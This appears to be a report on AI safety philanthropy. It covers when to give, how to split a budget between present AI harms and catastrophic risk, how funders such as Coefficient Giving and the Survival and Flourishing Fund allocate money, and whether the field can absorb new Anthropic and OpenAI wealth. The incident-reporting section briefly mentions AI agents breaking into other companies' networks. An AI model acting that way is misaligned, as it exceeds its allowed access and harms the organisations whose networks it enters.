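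Cotton-Barratt's point also affects the choice between working on present harms and working on catastrophic risk. A group that audits hiring software can examine the actual system, so it runs little risk of studying the wrong one. A funder who expects AGI in 30 years might reasonably prefer that audit to speculative research, even if they consider extinction far more serious. This reason for preferring work on present harms is weaker if AGI is three years away, because the systems that matter will probably resemble today's. Audits also go out of date, sometimes as soon as a company replaces its model.

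A funder can reduce the risk by choosing work that doesn't depend on one AI design. Rules for reporting incidents would apply to many kinds of AI, and an experienced investigator can learn a new system. According to the interview, researchers with five years left might keep to essentials such as making systems more transparent, while 30 years would leave room for theory.

### Coefficient Giving's case for urgency

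Coefficient Giving is rapidly increasing its AI grants this year because it thinks transformative AI could arrive within a few years, expects a wave of new donations, and believes organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use that money well. It therefore considers money received today worth more than money received in two years.

With a 7% annual return, spending now is better than saving for two years only if a dollar today does at least 14.5% more good than a dollar in two years. Coefficient gives no measurement of this difference, but grants to growing organisations could plausibly exceed that threshold. A grant that lets a group train its first research manager could determine whether the group can use $20 million in 2028. Coefficient has also made decisions faster. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved an initial $10 million for an institute to involve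 leading mathematicians in AI safety.

Cotton-Barratt's warning is less of a problem for grants of this kind, because much of what Coefficient wants to build is capacity, and a capable team can change subjects if AI develops unexpectedly. Coefficient also hedges: one team plans specifically for AI arriving within a few years, others prepare for a range of dates, and Coefficient still turns down many good proposals.

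### The current case for waiting

MacAskill and Tom Davidson argue instead for saving in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* They think investments could plausibly grow 10 to 100 times as AI transforms the economy. They also think money could still be useful after AGI arrives, because AI workers could then do safety research without the delays of hiring people. If investments grew tenfold, a simple calculation would favor spending now only if the chance of the saved money coming too late exceeded 90%.

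Multiplying the average future value of an investment by the average chance that the money arrives in time overstates the value of saving if returns are highest in the futures where money is most likely to arrive too late. Suppose there is a 50% chance of fast progress, in which $10 million of AI shares grows to $100 million but has an 80% chance of arriving too late. Otherwise progress stalls, the shares fall to $2 million and there is plenty of time to spend it. The shares are worth $51 million on average and have a 60% chance of arriving in time, which suggests about $31 million of useful spending. The expected amount is actually $11 million, the average of $20 million if progress is fast (20% of $100 million) and $2 million if it stalls.

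A crash in AI shares is a real possibility. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely frontier AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent reported that Claude estimated the chance at 10%, but the respondent would have guessed higher. For a donor who holds only AI shares, a 10% chance of an 80% fall in their value lowers the holding's expected value by about 8%. Another respondent pointed out that safety funding might matter less if AI stalled.

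MacAskill has estimated in a draft that a large donor might give away 5% of its current budget by the end of 2029. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* argues for 30–50%. MacAskill's figure works out to about 1.5% a year, half the rate that Cook and Corlouer considered too low. Manifund's works out to 9–15% a year, well within Cook and Corlouer's range.

Manifund's main argument for giving now is that many future donors already own AI shares, so their wealth will grow along with that of anyone who waits. A donor who gives $1 billion now might provide half of that year's philanthropy. If every fortune grew tenfold first, the same donor's $10 billion might be only 1% of the total. This drop matters if the good a donor does depends on their share of all giving, but it matters less if a safety project has a fixed price, since $10 billion would still buy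 ten times as much. Manifund also has an interest in faster giving, and suggests a $100 million grant to its own programme.

The two sides may also want different things from the money. A commenter on the forum version of Manifund's essay thought MacAskill saw more to gain from greatly improving a surviving civilisation than from preventing extinction. Money could still be valuable for that purpose after AGI arrives, as it is in Dickens's model. Cook and Corlouer's assumption is closer to the truth for a funder trying to prevent a catastrophe that AGI might cause. MacAskill also worries that philanthropy may depend on lessons that people can learn only one after another, by trying things in the real world. If so, a funder that waited would start learning too late, however many AI workers it could hire.

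MacAskill and Davidson think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, who can usually give to good opportunities, such as the applications that grantmaking.ai endorsed but couldn't fund, without exhausting the best ones. Before Anthropic went public, Jeff Kaufman, in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, expected donations to go a lot farther in the following months than they would a few years later, once the company's newly wealthy staff began giving. Most of that money has yet to arrive, and many employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until next spring, according to Pollard (2026) in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

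## Dividing a budget between present harms and catastrophic risk

A funder with a fixed budget for the year can use the same procedure to divide it among any mix of projects. The funder states its aim, lists the projects it could pay for, and estimates how much good the next dollar would do in each. It then moves money from projects where the next dollar does less good to projects where it does more, until the next dollar would do equal good in all of them. It then changes the assumptions it trusts least and repeats the exercise.

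A funder's aim can largely determine how it divides its budget, before any calculation. A funder that wants to "prevent deaths from AI" has already excluded work on hiring discrimination, while one that wants to "reduce harm from AI" still has to decide how many wrongful job rejections matter as much as one death.

### A worked split

Suppose a foundation has $100 million to divide in a world where present harms already receive $50 million and catastrophic risk $100 million. It values the total spending on each agenda as

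value = a·ln(k + x)

Here x is the foundation's own contribution in millions of dollars, k is what others have already spent, a is the weight the foundation gives the agenda, and ln is the natural logarithm. Under this formula, every doubling of an agenda's total funding adds the same amount of good, so each extra dollar adds less than the one before. The value of the next million is a/(k + x). The foundation sets a at 1 for present harms and 2 for catastrophic risk.

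If it starts with an even split, the next million is worth 1/100, or 0.010, for present harms and 2/150, or 0.013, for catastrophic risk, so it should move money towards catastrophic risk. The two values are equal, at 0.012, when present harms get about $33 million and catastrophic risk about $67 million. Including the earlier spending, the totals are then $83 million and $167 million, the same one-to-two ratio as the weights.

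If the foundation halves the weight on catastrophic risk, so that both weights are 1, the totals should be equal, at $125 million each. Present harms then get $75 million of the new money and catastrophic risk gets $25 million, so the larger share now goes to present harms instead of catastrophic risk.

### What this means for people who disagree about the risk

The weight on catastrophic risk combines how likely a catastrophe is, how bad it would be and how much funding would help. Suppose the foundation chose a weight of 2 because it puts the probability at 10%, and would change the weight in proportion to that probability. The last column of the table shows how much of the best possible gain an even split would achieve.

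| Probability of catastrophe | Weight | Present harms | Catastrophic risk | Gain from an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | $0 | $100M | 83% |
| 10% | 2 | $33M | $67M | 98% |
| 5% | 1 | $75M | $25M | 96% |
| 2.5% | 0.5 | $100M | $0 | 82% |
| 1% | 0.2 | $100M | $0 | 70% |

The survey Jones cites produced medians of 5% and 10% for two wordings of the question. A foundation that relied on it would move about $42 million from one agenda to the other depending on which wording it used. Anyone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 20% or more would give the whole budget to catastrophic risk, and anyone who puts it below about 3.3% would give all of it to present harms.

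But changing the probability estimate affects the best split much more than the good it achieves. Two trustees who put the probability at 5% and 10% could agree to give each cause $50 million, and each would think the foundation had lost less than 4% of the possible gain. They would waste more by spending months arguing about the probability. A compromise loses more when their estimates are far apart. A trustee who put the probability at 1% would think an even split gave up 30% of the gain.

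A higher probability of catastrophe doesn't always justify a higher weight, because the foundation is paying to reduce the risk. In Gan's model, extra safety work hardly lowered the risk when safety research was unproductive. Someone who thinks catastrophe is nearly certain, whatever anyone spends, should give it a low weight. Two people who both put the probability at 10% can also disagree about the split if one of them thinks safety research rarely works. Trustees who can't agree on the probability may get further by asking what a particular grant would change.

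### Arguments for giving priority to catastrophic risk

The main argument for funding work on catastrophic risk is scale. A catastrophe could kill all eight billion people alive, while even a widely used hiring system affects only the people who apply for jobs through it. The chatbot safeguard in the earlier example cost $50 million a year and prevented six deaths. A $50 million grant for work on catastrophic risk would prevent as many expected deaths if it lowered the chance of extinction by only about one in 1.3 billion.

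The bar looks extremely low, but nobody can measure a change that small or even be sure of its direction. A paper on deception might help a company make its models honest, or it might reassure the company enough to release a dangerous model sooner. The scale of a catastrophe is a strong reason to look for projects that could affect the outcome, but it can't show that a given project would.

The futurists Baum describes also count future generations, so the stakes are far larger for them. They think even a small probability of a danger centuries away justifies attention.

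Neglect used to be another argument for funding work on catastrophic risk. When the field was tiny, a new donor could expect to find excellent projects without funding. Judging by foundation funding, present harms are now more neglected. Suppose the existing spending in the worked example were this year's $1.4 billion for AI safety and $100 million for present harms. The next $100 million should then all go to present harms if catastrophic risk has a weight of 7 or less, and all to catastrophic risk only if the weight is at least 15. With the higher estimate of $1.9 billion for AI safety, these thresholds rise to 9.5 and 20.

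People who put catastrophic risk first can accept those figures and still call it neglected, because they think the problem is hundreds of times larger than present harms. They can also point out that the $100 million leaves out some spending on present harms. Whether a problem is neglected depends on how much is spent relative to its size, so people who disagree about the size of catastrophic risk will also disagree about whether it is neglected.

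### Arguments for giving priority to present harms

Present harms are more certain than a future catastrophe. This is still a reason to fund work on them, because a funder knows which systems cause them and who could fix them. Uncertainty lowers the value of a speculative grant, but rarely to zero. In 2015, the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about future AI to worrying about "overpopulation on Mars". According to Baum, his reason was that the future is too uncertain to consider meaningfully. Ng's comparison is much less convincing now that leading researchers expect AGI within a few years.

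Measurable results also let a funder correct its mistakes. A foundation could spend $1 million on each of five chatbot safeguards, measure them after a year, and put its next $5 million into the one that worked best. If it funded five theories of how to control superintelligence instead, it might have little more evidence for choosing among them a year later. But funders risk favoring whatever they can count. Even among present harms, wrongful rejections are easier to count than the slow loss of privacy.

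The argument from justice holds that people who have been wronged have a claim to help, regardless of how large or certain the benefit is. When biased software rejects a qualified applicant, that applicant has been wronged, and companies profit from the system that caused it. On this view, a tiny reduction in other people's risk can't override the applicant's claim, however many people benefit. AlgorithmWatch's objection to expected-value calculations rests on a similar idea.

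There are two good replies. First, companies that risk everyone's lives without asking also commit an injustice, so justice doesn't clearly favour present harms. Second, the duty to right a wrong belongs mainly to whoever committed it, so a foundation that had nothing to do with the hiring software may be free to help others first. But the applicant may have no realistic way to make the company pay, and a small grant for legal advice could change that.

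A funder who accepts the argument from justice has to decide how to apply it to the budget. The funder can give present harms more weight, but a high enough chance of catastrophe will still outweigh them. Alternatively, the funder can reserve a minimum amount for present harms, regardless of any forecast.

### Dividing by worldview

*Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) gave a general defence of setting money aside in this way. Karnofsky, who co-founded the organisation that became Coefficient Giving, used "worldview" for a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving, whether about facts, morality or how to reason under uncertainty. Under worldview diversification, a funder that finds several worldviews plausible puts substantial money behind each, not just its best guess.

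Part of the case for spreading the budget across worldviews relies on diminishing returns. Karnofsky guessed that for a cause like AI risk, once funding had reached tens of millions of dollars a year, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a tenth of the budget achieves 5 units of good under the best one and 1 unit under each of the others. Putting the whole budget into the best one would achieve 10 units, while spreading it evenly would achieve 5 + 9, or 14.

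Equalising the value of the next dollar across worldviews does better still. With the same diminishing returns, the best worldview would get about 53% of the money and each of the others about 5%, for a total of 15.7 units. This part of Karnofsky's case therefore supports the ordinary procedure more than it supports fixed shares. Also, if the best worldview were more than nine times as good as the others, spending everything on it would beat an even spread.

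Karnofsky's other main argument doesn't require a common unit of good. In it, people with different values negotiate before they know which of them will be rich. They might agree that whoever ends up with most of the money will support everyone's causes, up to the point of diminishing returns. With ten people and the same returns as before, the rich person's favourite cause would still achieve half of what it would with all the money, and the other nine causes would gain a great deal.

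Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* now relies mainly on the idea that some values have no shared scale. Coefficient Giving divides money according to how credible each worldview seems overall. It has no precise formula and accepts that the result won't be the best by any single standard. It thinks smaller donors, or those with firm convictions, can reasonably concentrate on one area.

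For AI, a foundation might reserve $40 million for people who have suffered wrongs and $60 million for preventing extinction. These shares wouldn't change if the trustees' estimate of the risk fell from 10% to 5%, so the budget would be much more stable than in the worked example. But the trustees would still have to agree on the split, and could argue about it for just as long.

Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, showed that giving each cause a fixed share of the budget every year can leave both causes worse off. A funder's choices in a given year imply a range for how much it values one kind of good relative to another. If the quality of projects changes but the shares don't, the ranges implied in different years can contradict each other.

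Suppose the last $1 million for hiring audits would prevent 100 wrongful rejections this year and 300 next year, because a large employer will open its system to auditors next year. The last $1 million for deception tests would produce four useful tests this year and two next year. If the foundation moves $1 million from audits to tests this year and $1 million from tests to audits next year, it prevents 200 more rejections and gains two tests, while each agenda gets the same total over the two years.

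Sempere considered letting the worldviews trade with each other, but the exchange rate would then depend on who negotiated best. He preferred to estimate relative values across causes and equalise the value of the next dollar spent on each, though he conceded that such estimates are very rudimentary for speculative work on the long-term future. Coefficient would reply that some values have no correct exchange rate. That objection doesn't apply to the swap above, which needs no exchange rate between rejections and tests, but the swap does require someone to predict a year in advance that the audits will improve.

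Sempere also quotes a rule that the organisation proposed in 2017. It should give up a modest and ordinary amount of good under one worldview when doing so would achieve an unusually large amount under another. The rule would permit trades like the one above without a full set of estimates, although somebody would still have to judge what counts as "modest".

### Work that may serve both agendas

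A project that helped both agendas would reduce the need to divide the budget. Baum (2016) proposed three ways to address near-term and long-term AI together: persuading AI researchers to care about benefits to society, doing technical research on safer systems, and setting government policy. He gave the example of unwanted side effects. A military drone might kill civilians while attacking its target, and a superintelligence built to trade shares might attack people in pursuit of profit. Research on preventing side effects could help with both.

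Present harms and catastrophic risks resemble each other, but only in a very general way. A method that makes a drone identify civilians more reliably might do nothing to restrain a system that identifies them correctly and harms them anyway. Whether a project helps with both problems depends on its details, as interpretability, evaluations, incident reporting and liability show.

Krakovna named interpretability as useful for both present harms and catastrophic risk. A researcher can look for the part of a model that tracks an applicant's sex, alter it and see whether the score changes. Another can use the same technique to look for a part that becomes active when a model is lying. But the results for one problem mostly don't help with the other, since knowing how one model represents lying won't reveal bias in an employer's hiring software. Few ethics researchers in Silva's count analysed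 the inside of a model, and an auditor can test for bias with paired applications instead. A grant for interpretability therefore mainly funds work on catastrophic risk unless it pays for work on both kinds of problem.

Evaluations overlap even less, because a test finds only what its designers look for. A model can pass every test for deception and still rank women's applications below men's. The two agendas can still share resources such as a legal right of access to models, secure computers and independent assessors who know how to run trials. But whoever controls the assessors can restrict what they examine, as the British government did when it excluded bias from its institute's work. Funding these resources therefore serves both agendas only if the assessors' remit covers both.

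Incident reporting could help address both present harms and catastrophic risk. The same staff and database could collect reports of injuries to chatbot users, biased decisions and agents breaking into other companies' networks. Small incidents can also warn of larger ones, as the Hugging Face hack did for people who study loss of control. Whether one system covers all these cases depends on the legal threshold for reporting. The single-incident rule in California and New York would miss deaths spread across many chatbot conversations. Florida's planned form for companion apps could collect those cases but has no obvious place to report a rogue agent. A single system with a low threshold would help both agendas, but staff would have many more reports to read.

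Liability works well when a victim can sue and the defendant can afford to pay. A company that expects to compensate the families of teenagers harmed by its chatbot has a reason to make the chatbot safer. Liability is a weaker deterrent against catastrophes because a company can't pay more than it is worth, and nobody could sue after an extinction. A company worth $500 billion has no more to lose in court from causing $50 trillion of damage than from causing $500 billion. Liability can still reduce catastrophic risk indirectly, if precautions against small accidents also prevent large ones. It is also less effective against discrimination, because rejected applicants rarely know that software treated them unfairly and would need an audit before they could bring a case.

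A funder can score a shared project by adding up its benefits to each agenda. Suppose the next $1 million spent elsewhere would produce 5 points of good, and a $1 million reporting system would produce 3 points for each agenda. The system is worth funding because it produces 6 points in total, but neither agenda's budget would fund it alone because each would count only 3. Separate budgets can therefore leave good shared projects unfunded unless the people managing those budgets talk to each other.

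### Common errors

Some mistakes in dividing a budget are easy to make even with good estimates:

- Comparing averages. In the earlier example of the auditors and the deception testers, this would have sent the last $1 million to the wrong group.
- Counting one benefit twice. If a reporting system and a bias audit would both lead the same employer to withdraw the same software, funding both prevents those rejections only once. A project's full cost should also appear only once, however many agendas it serves.
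- Ignoring other donors. If someone else adds $50 million to catastrophic risk in the worked example, the best split of the foundation's money changes from $33 million and $67 million to $50 million each.
- Dividing something that works only as a whole. The procedure assumes that each extra dollar does less good than the one before. A testing laboratory that needs $30 million to open gets no use from $15 million, so the funder should compare paying for all of it with paying for none.
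- Discounting for doubt twice. A trustee who has already lowered the weight on catastrophic risk because the evidence is thin shouldn't then reserve extra money for present harms for the same reason.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's tracks

The Survival and Flourishing Fund comes closest to using the procedure. Its evaluators estimate the value of giving each applicant another dollar at different levels of funding, and revise their estimates as they talk to each other. The donor makes similar estimates of the value of deferring to each evaluator. Software then simulates many ways of delegating the money, and the donor can adjust the result, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

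The Survival and Flourishing Fund has run a Freedom Track and a Fairness Track alongside its Main Track since 2024. *S-Process Tracks* (2026) defines a fair society as one where morally arbitrary facts don't avoidably determine people's life chances, and a free society as one where people can pursue their goals without fear of arbitrary interference from those in power. The fund gave each value its own evaluators because it thought values associated with the political left or right could lose out in a search for consensus. It also planned a budget for each track. This arrangement resembles dividing money by worldview.

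The results were very different from the plans. The table shows the Survival and Flourishing Fund's plan for 2026 and the outcome that Manifund reports, with the previous year for comparison.

| Evaluators | 2025 plan | 2025 result | 2026 plan | 2026 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $6–12M | $15.0M | $10–20M | $13.5M |
| Freedom Track | $2–4M | $14.0M | $2–4M | $31.2M |
| Fairness Track | $2–4M | $1.8M | $2–4M | $8.0M |
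| Average of all evaluators | none | $3.6M | none | $10.4M |

The last row is a simulated evaluator that averages everyone's estimates. In 2026 the Freedom Track was supposed to get about 14% of the money and got 49%, while the Main Track's share fell from a planned 71% to 21%. Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second donor that year, which helps explain why the total was so large but not why the shares changed so much. A process that follows estimates of marginal value can easily depart from a budget that someone wrote before seeing the applications. But the donors' choice of which evaluators to trust could also account for much of the change.

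Evaluators in every track can recommend any eligible application, and in 2025 they often crossed the boundaries between tracks, so the Fairness Track isn't the fund's budget for present harms. The Fairness evaluators' largest recommendation was $318,000 for GovAI, and they recommended $170,000 each for FAR.AI and a responsible AI laboratory at Cornell University. The Freedom evaluators accounted for nearly all of the $1.6 million recommended for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is best known for its warnings about extinction. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts AI's share of the fund's 2025 money at 86% and biosecurity's at 7%, but doesn't separate present harms from catastrophic risk.

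The company that runs the rounds can also refuse to carry out a grant if it thinks the possible harm outweighs the benefit. In 2026 it asked nine outside organisations for non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 disputed proposals, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026). Refusals address the possibility that extra money does harm, which the worked example's formula rules out.

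### Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation

Coefficient Giving guides its work by four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and one that includes animals. None of them reserves money for the present harms of AI. An audit of how American employers use AI in hiring would probably have to compete under global health and wellbeing, where the funder looks for measurable gains and often concentrates on some of the world's poorest people. The audit would struggle to compete with malaria prevention. A funder can divide its money among several moral outlooks and still give almost nothing to one of the two AI agendas.

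Coefficient Giving divides its AI work into teams by subject, except for one team that Claire Zabel started in 2025 to plan for advanced AI arriving within a few years. Keeping that team separate protects urgent plans from competition with slower projects, but all the teams work mainly on catastrophic risk.

The OpenAI Foundation mixes the agendas more than either of the others. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the foundation's AI resilience programme. His *Resilience in the age of AI* set out four areas in June 2026: defence against engineered pandemics, cybersecurity for critical systems, the safety of AI models, and AI's impact on young people. The model safety money is meant for independent evaluators, public infrastructure for checking models in use, and alignment research. The work on young people will begin with independent research on how AI affects their learning, development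 and relationships, which Zaremba hopes will lead to product safety standards.

Zaremba chose the areas for their "large, near-term risks and immediate impact", a criterion that work on present harms and work on catastrophic risk can both meet. He gave no budget for any of the four, so nobody outside the foundation can tell how much of the money will go to young people. Jobs and other economic effects have a separate programme. Hiring discrimination isn't on the list, so a bias-audit group could go unfunded even if the foundation spent as much on young people as on model safety.

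## Whether the field could use a large increase well

The OpenAI Foundation and the people who own Anthropic's shares could soon give away far more than the $1.4 billion to $1.9 billion that the main funders expect to commit to AI safety this year. How much good this money would do depends partly on the field's absorptive capacity, the amount it can use well in a year. A single organisation has a similar limit, called its room for more funding. For example, a group that tests AI models for deception and has two research managers might use another $2 million well but waste most of another $20 million.

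### What donors have promised

Anthropic priced its shares at $83, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, and they began trading on 19 November 2026. The table uses their closing price on 23 November, $87.64. Most of the table's figures come from Canelakes (2026), *'Voluntary, revocable'*. The value of the OpenAI Foundation's stake comes from a tax filing quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

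| Source | Value | How firm it is | When shares could be sold or given | Set aside for AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74B | Anthropic has contributed the shares but owns the fund | No timetable | Nothing announced |
| Employees' pledges and the company's match | $70B | Pledges under a company plan | By mid-May 2027 for most | No fixed share |
| Founders' pledge | $118B | Voluntary and revocable | Some around May 2027, the rest by November 2027 | Nothing announced |
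| OpenAI Foundation | $167B at the end of 2025 | The foundation already owns its stake | No date for a large sale, but it already makes grants | An estimated $250M in 2026 |

The Public Benefit Fund started with 5% of Anthropic's shares. The board can add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half, which would first happen at a share price of about $124.50. Anthropic set the fund up as a company it owns, not as a charity, so that the fund could give in almost any form except lobbying and political donations. *Investing in the public benefit* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company does its safety research in-house because that work also has commercial value. The paper's main example of what the fund might do is help workers who lose out to AI. The fund could therefore spend all $74 billion without making any AI safety grants.

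About half of Anthropic's employees have joined its donation programme. The company gives three shares for every share pledged by longer-serving staff, and one for every share pledged by newer staff. Weinberg's *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* reports that the company has already had to tell investors what this matching costs. Employees can choose to support AI safety, but also other causes such as malaria or animal welfare.

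Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the pledge at $79 billion in October, using the price from the last private funding round. A month later the same pledge was worth $118 billion. The founders have not decided who will get the money or when, and the company warns in its filing that they can withdraw the pledge.

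The OpenAI Foundation's position is stronger, since it owns about 26% of OpenAI and has rights to more shares. In October 2025 it promised $25 billion for medical research and AI resilience, without setting a deadline or specifying how the money would be divided between them. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations that year. By early December 2026 it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*.

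All of these values depend on share prices. A $1 change in Anthropic's share price moves the combined value of the fund, the employees' pledges and the match by about $1.6 billion, roughly what the 13 funders in Manifund's table will commit to AI safety in 2026. In September, Stan (2026) wrote in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next $40 billion a year depended on two stock listings, including Anthropic's.

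### How much they might give each year

The $40 billion is close to the lower end of an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, who runs public-goods projects at the payments company Stripe. In May 2026, Ransohoff (2026) predicted in *The third wave of American philanthropy* that AI would bring about $370 billion in new charitable assets and $37 billion to $100 billion in giving each year, for all causes. The lower figure assumes that donors give away 10% of the assets annually.

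Rich people rarely give that fast. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) quotes Nick Allardice, who runs the charity GiveDirectly, as saying that the very wealthy usually give about 1.2% of their assets a year. At that rate, $370 billion would produce $4.4 billion a year for all causes combined. The article adds that almost no major billionaires except MacKenzie Scott and Chuck Feeney have consistently given away 10% a year.

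Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, considers 10% plausible for these donors, though he stresses that both the rate and the asset values are very uncertain. In the same discussion, Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich put the historical rate at 1–1.5%. But Ransohoff's estimate could be too low because, as Reich also said, donors who expect AGI within ten years may want to spend most of their money before it arrives.

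So far the OpenAI Foundation looks more like the donors the sceptics describe than the ones Ransohoff describes. It has approved $1 billion in eight months, an annual rate of about 0.9% of its stake, and has paid out less than it has approved. But it has had only about a year to hire staff and choose programmes, so its rate of giving could rise quickly.

Much of the employees' money may first go into donor-advised funds, accounts that give donors their tax deduction immediately but let them choose charities later, with no minimum payout. Fortune (2026) reports that Americans hold over $300 billion in such accounts and pay out about a quarter of it each year. An employee who filled an account in May 2027 and gave away a quarter of the balance every year would still have 42% of the money in May 2030, before any investment gains. Reich pointed out that some people leave their accounts untouched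 for decades, which the average doesn't show.

Some of Ransohoff's other critics doubt that spending the money would be hard. US giving grew by $30 billion last year, according to *the third wave of philanthropy needs a new marketplace*, and the Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* collects proposals for spending $50 billion a year, including a large expansion of vaccine programmes. But these arguments concern charity as a whole, which can spend more by buying more vaccines. AI safety has perhaps 1,500 people, so $50 billion a year would come to about $33 million per person.

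### What happened to FTX's grantees

AI safety organisations have already expanded once by relying on a new fortune. The FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues, opened in February 2022 and planned to spend at least $100 million that year, much of it on catastrophic risks. By September it had committed about $160 million. After the FTX exchange collapsed that November, the fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised.

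Some grantees had hired people or turned down other donors because they expected the money. Others had already spent theirs and knew they might have to return it to FTX's creditors. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruism projects, later agreed to repay about $27 million.

Unlike Bankman-Fried's fraud, an ordinary fall in Anthropic's share price would not lead creditors to demand old grants back, but it could leave donors unable to pay grants they had promised. Suppose a donor promises a group $4 million a year for three years and plans to sell shares for each payment when it is due. If the shares lose 80% of their value after the first payment, the $8 million set aside for the other two is worth $1.6 million, and the group gets $5.6 million instead of $12 million. The donor could remove this risk by selling all the shares at the start and keeping the cash.

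Having several donors helps less if they all own the same kind of shares. Chen suspects that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, who already fund much of AI safety, have a lot of their wealth in AI. If so, a crash in AI shares could shrink existing and new funding together. Share prices could fall while AI kept improving, so the need for safety funding might not fall with them. Even if AI did stall, bias-audit groups would still have work to do, because employers would go on using the hiring software they already had.

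The head of the Wild Animal Initiative, an effective altruist group that was preparing for Anthropic's money, told Pollard that the movement had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. For an AI safety group, that could mean keeping enough cash to cover a year's costs and signing a long lease only if it already has the money to pay for it.

### A model of what the field could use

PierreChuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, tried to estimate how much of this wealth would reach AI safety and how much the field could use. The model, published in July, starts with $221.5 billion from the OpenAI Foundation and $78.3 billion from Anthropic's founders. It then estimates how much of each holding the owners can sell, how much of the proceeds they will give away each year, and what share of those donations will go to AI safety, strictly defined. Finally, it compares the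 result with the field's capacity, adjusted for the supply of talent.

In the main case, the money available for AI safety jumps from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, when both pools become easier to sell, and then stays level until 2035. The field can use only $0.92 billion of it in 2028. The unused money from 2028 to 2032 totals about $20 billion, which funders would have to hold, spend elsewhere or use to build capacity. By 2033 the field can use all the money available each year, and by 2035 it could use $14.86 billion.

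On these figures, capacity would grow by about 50% a year between 2028 and 2035. AI safety's workforce grew by about 40% a year from 2022 to 2025, starting from a few hundred people. Sustaining a slightly faster rate for seven years, from a much larger base, would be remarkable. Even then, the field would not finish spending the $20 billion until around 2036. On Hassabis's timelines, much of it would be spent too late to help prepare for AGI.

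The estimate of incoming money is just as uncertain. Updating the founders' pledge to its November value would raise the annual total from $6.84 billion to about $8.7 billion. The main case also leaves out Anthropic's employees and the Public Benefit Fund, which the company announced three months after the model appeared. But if donors gave only 1.2% of their assets a year, the two pools in the model would provide $3.6 billion for all causes. If a third of that went to AI safety, the field would receive about $1.2 billion and have hardly any backlog. A large backlog would build up only if these donors behaved very differently from earlier ones.

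PierreChuzeville calls the work a scenario and not a forecast, and invites readers to change the assumptions.

### Checking the model against this year's grants

In the model, the whole field can use $920 million in 2028, but Coefficient Giving alone expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The model's figure for AI safety funding in 2025 is also only $220 million, though Coefficient committed $351 million that year. The model's stricter definition of AI safety may explain part of the difference.

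The rest may come from comparing the money committed with the money used in a year. If Coefficient's grants last three years on average, $1 billion of them pays for about $333 million of work a year. A recipient may also need time to hire before it can spend its first payment. Coefficient could therefore commit $1 billion in 2026 even if the field can use less than that each year.

Spreading the grants over time doesn't fully reconcile them with the estimate, though. Suppose the funders in Manifund's table commit $1.4 billion to $1.9 billion again in 2027, and every grant since 2025 is paid out evenly over three years. Organisations would then have $1.1 billion to $1.4 billion to spend in 2027, which is more than the $0.92 billion they could absorb in 2028 under the model. Either the field will waste some of that money or its capacity is growing faster than in the model.

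Grant totals can't distinguish between these possibilities. A funder can expect a grant to do good, and the recipient can find someone to hire, without the work turning out to be useful. To find out, funders would have to compare what their newest grants achieved with what similar grants achieved when the field was smaller.

If the field could use twice as much each year as the model assumes, the backlog would fall from $20 billion to about $11-12 billion. The $6.84 billion would still come to about $4.6 million a year for each person now in the field. The objection is therefore a good reason to expect that AI safety can use more than $0.92 billion in 2028, but not seven times as much.

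### Computing power, pay and new organisations

Neglect is still the simplest argument for a large increase. AI safety is tiny compared with the industry it studies, and Jones's calculations can justify far higher spending if the risk is high enough. But neglect suggests only that good opportunities probably remain, and the field has already taken some of the best ones after tripling its funding in a year. Endorsed projects that went unfunded are better evidence, though the 58 at grantmaking.ai would have cost a few million dollars, not billions.

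Researchers could use much more money for computing power without waiting for anyone to be trained. About 500 of the 600 technical researchers in McAleese's count worked outside the three largest AI companies. Giving each of them $1 million of computing power a year would use $500 million, more than half of the whole field's funding for 2028 in the model. They could then run deception tests on larger AI models and repeat experiments that they can now afford to run only once.

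Additional money would help less as budgets grew. In Gan's model, doubling the share of a company's computing power that goes to safety speeds up its safety research by only about a fifth. Many of the most important experiments also require access to models that companies have not released, and renting more computing power cannot substitute for that access.

Higher pay could attract researchers from AI companies, but it also raises the cost of employing everyone already in the field. Suppose 100 research managers earn $300,000 a year, and doubling their pay attracts ten more. The total bill rises from $30 million to $66 million, so each extra manager costs $3.6 million a year. That could be worthwhile if each one made ten junior researchers productive, but it would be a poor use of money if the new managers were no better than people who would have come for a small raise. A funder can limit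 the cost by offering more only for posts that employers can't fill, though existing staff may then feel cheated.

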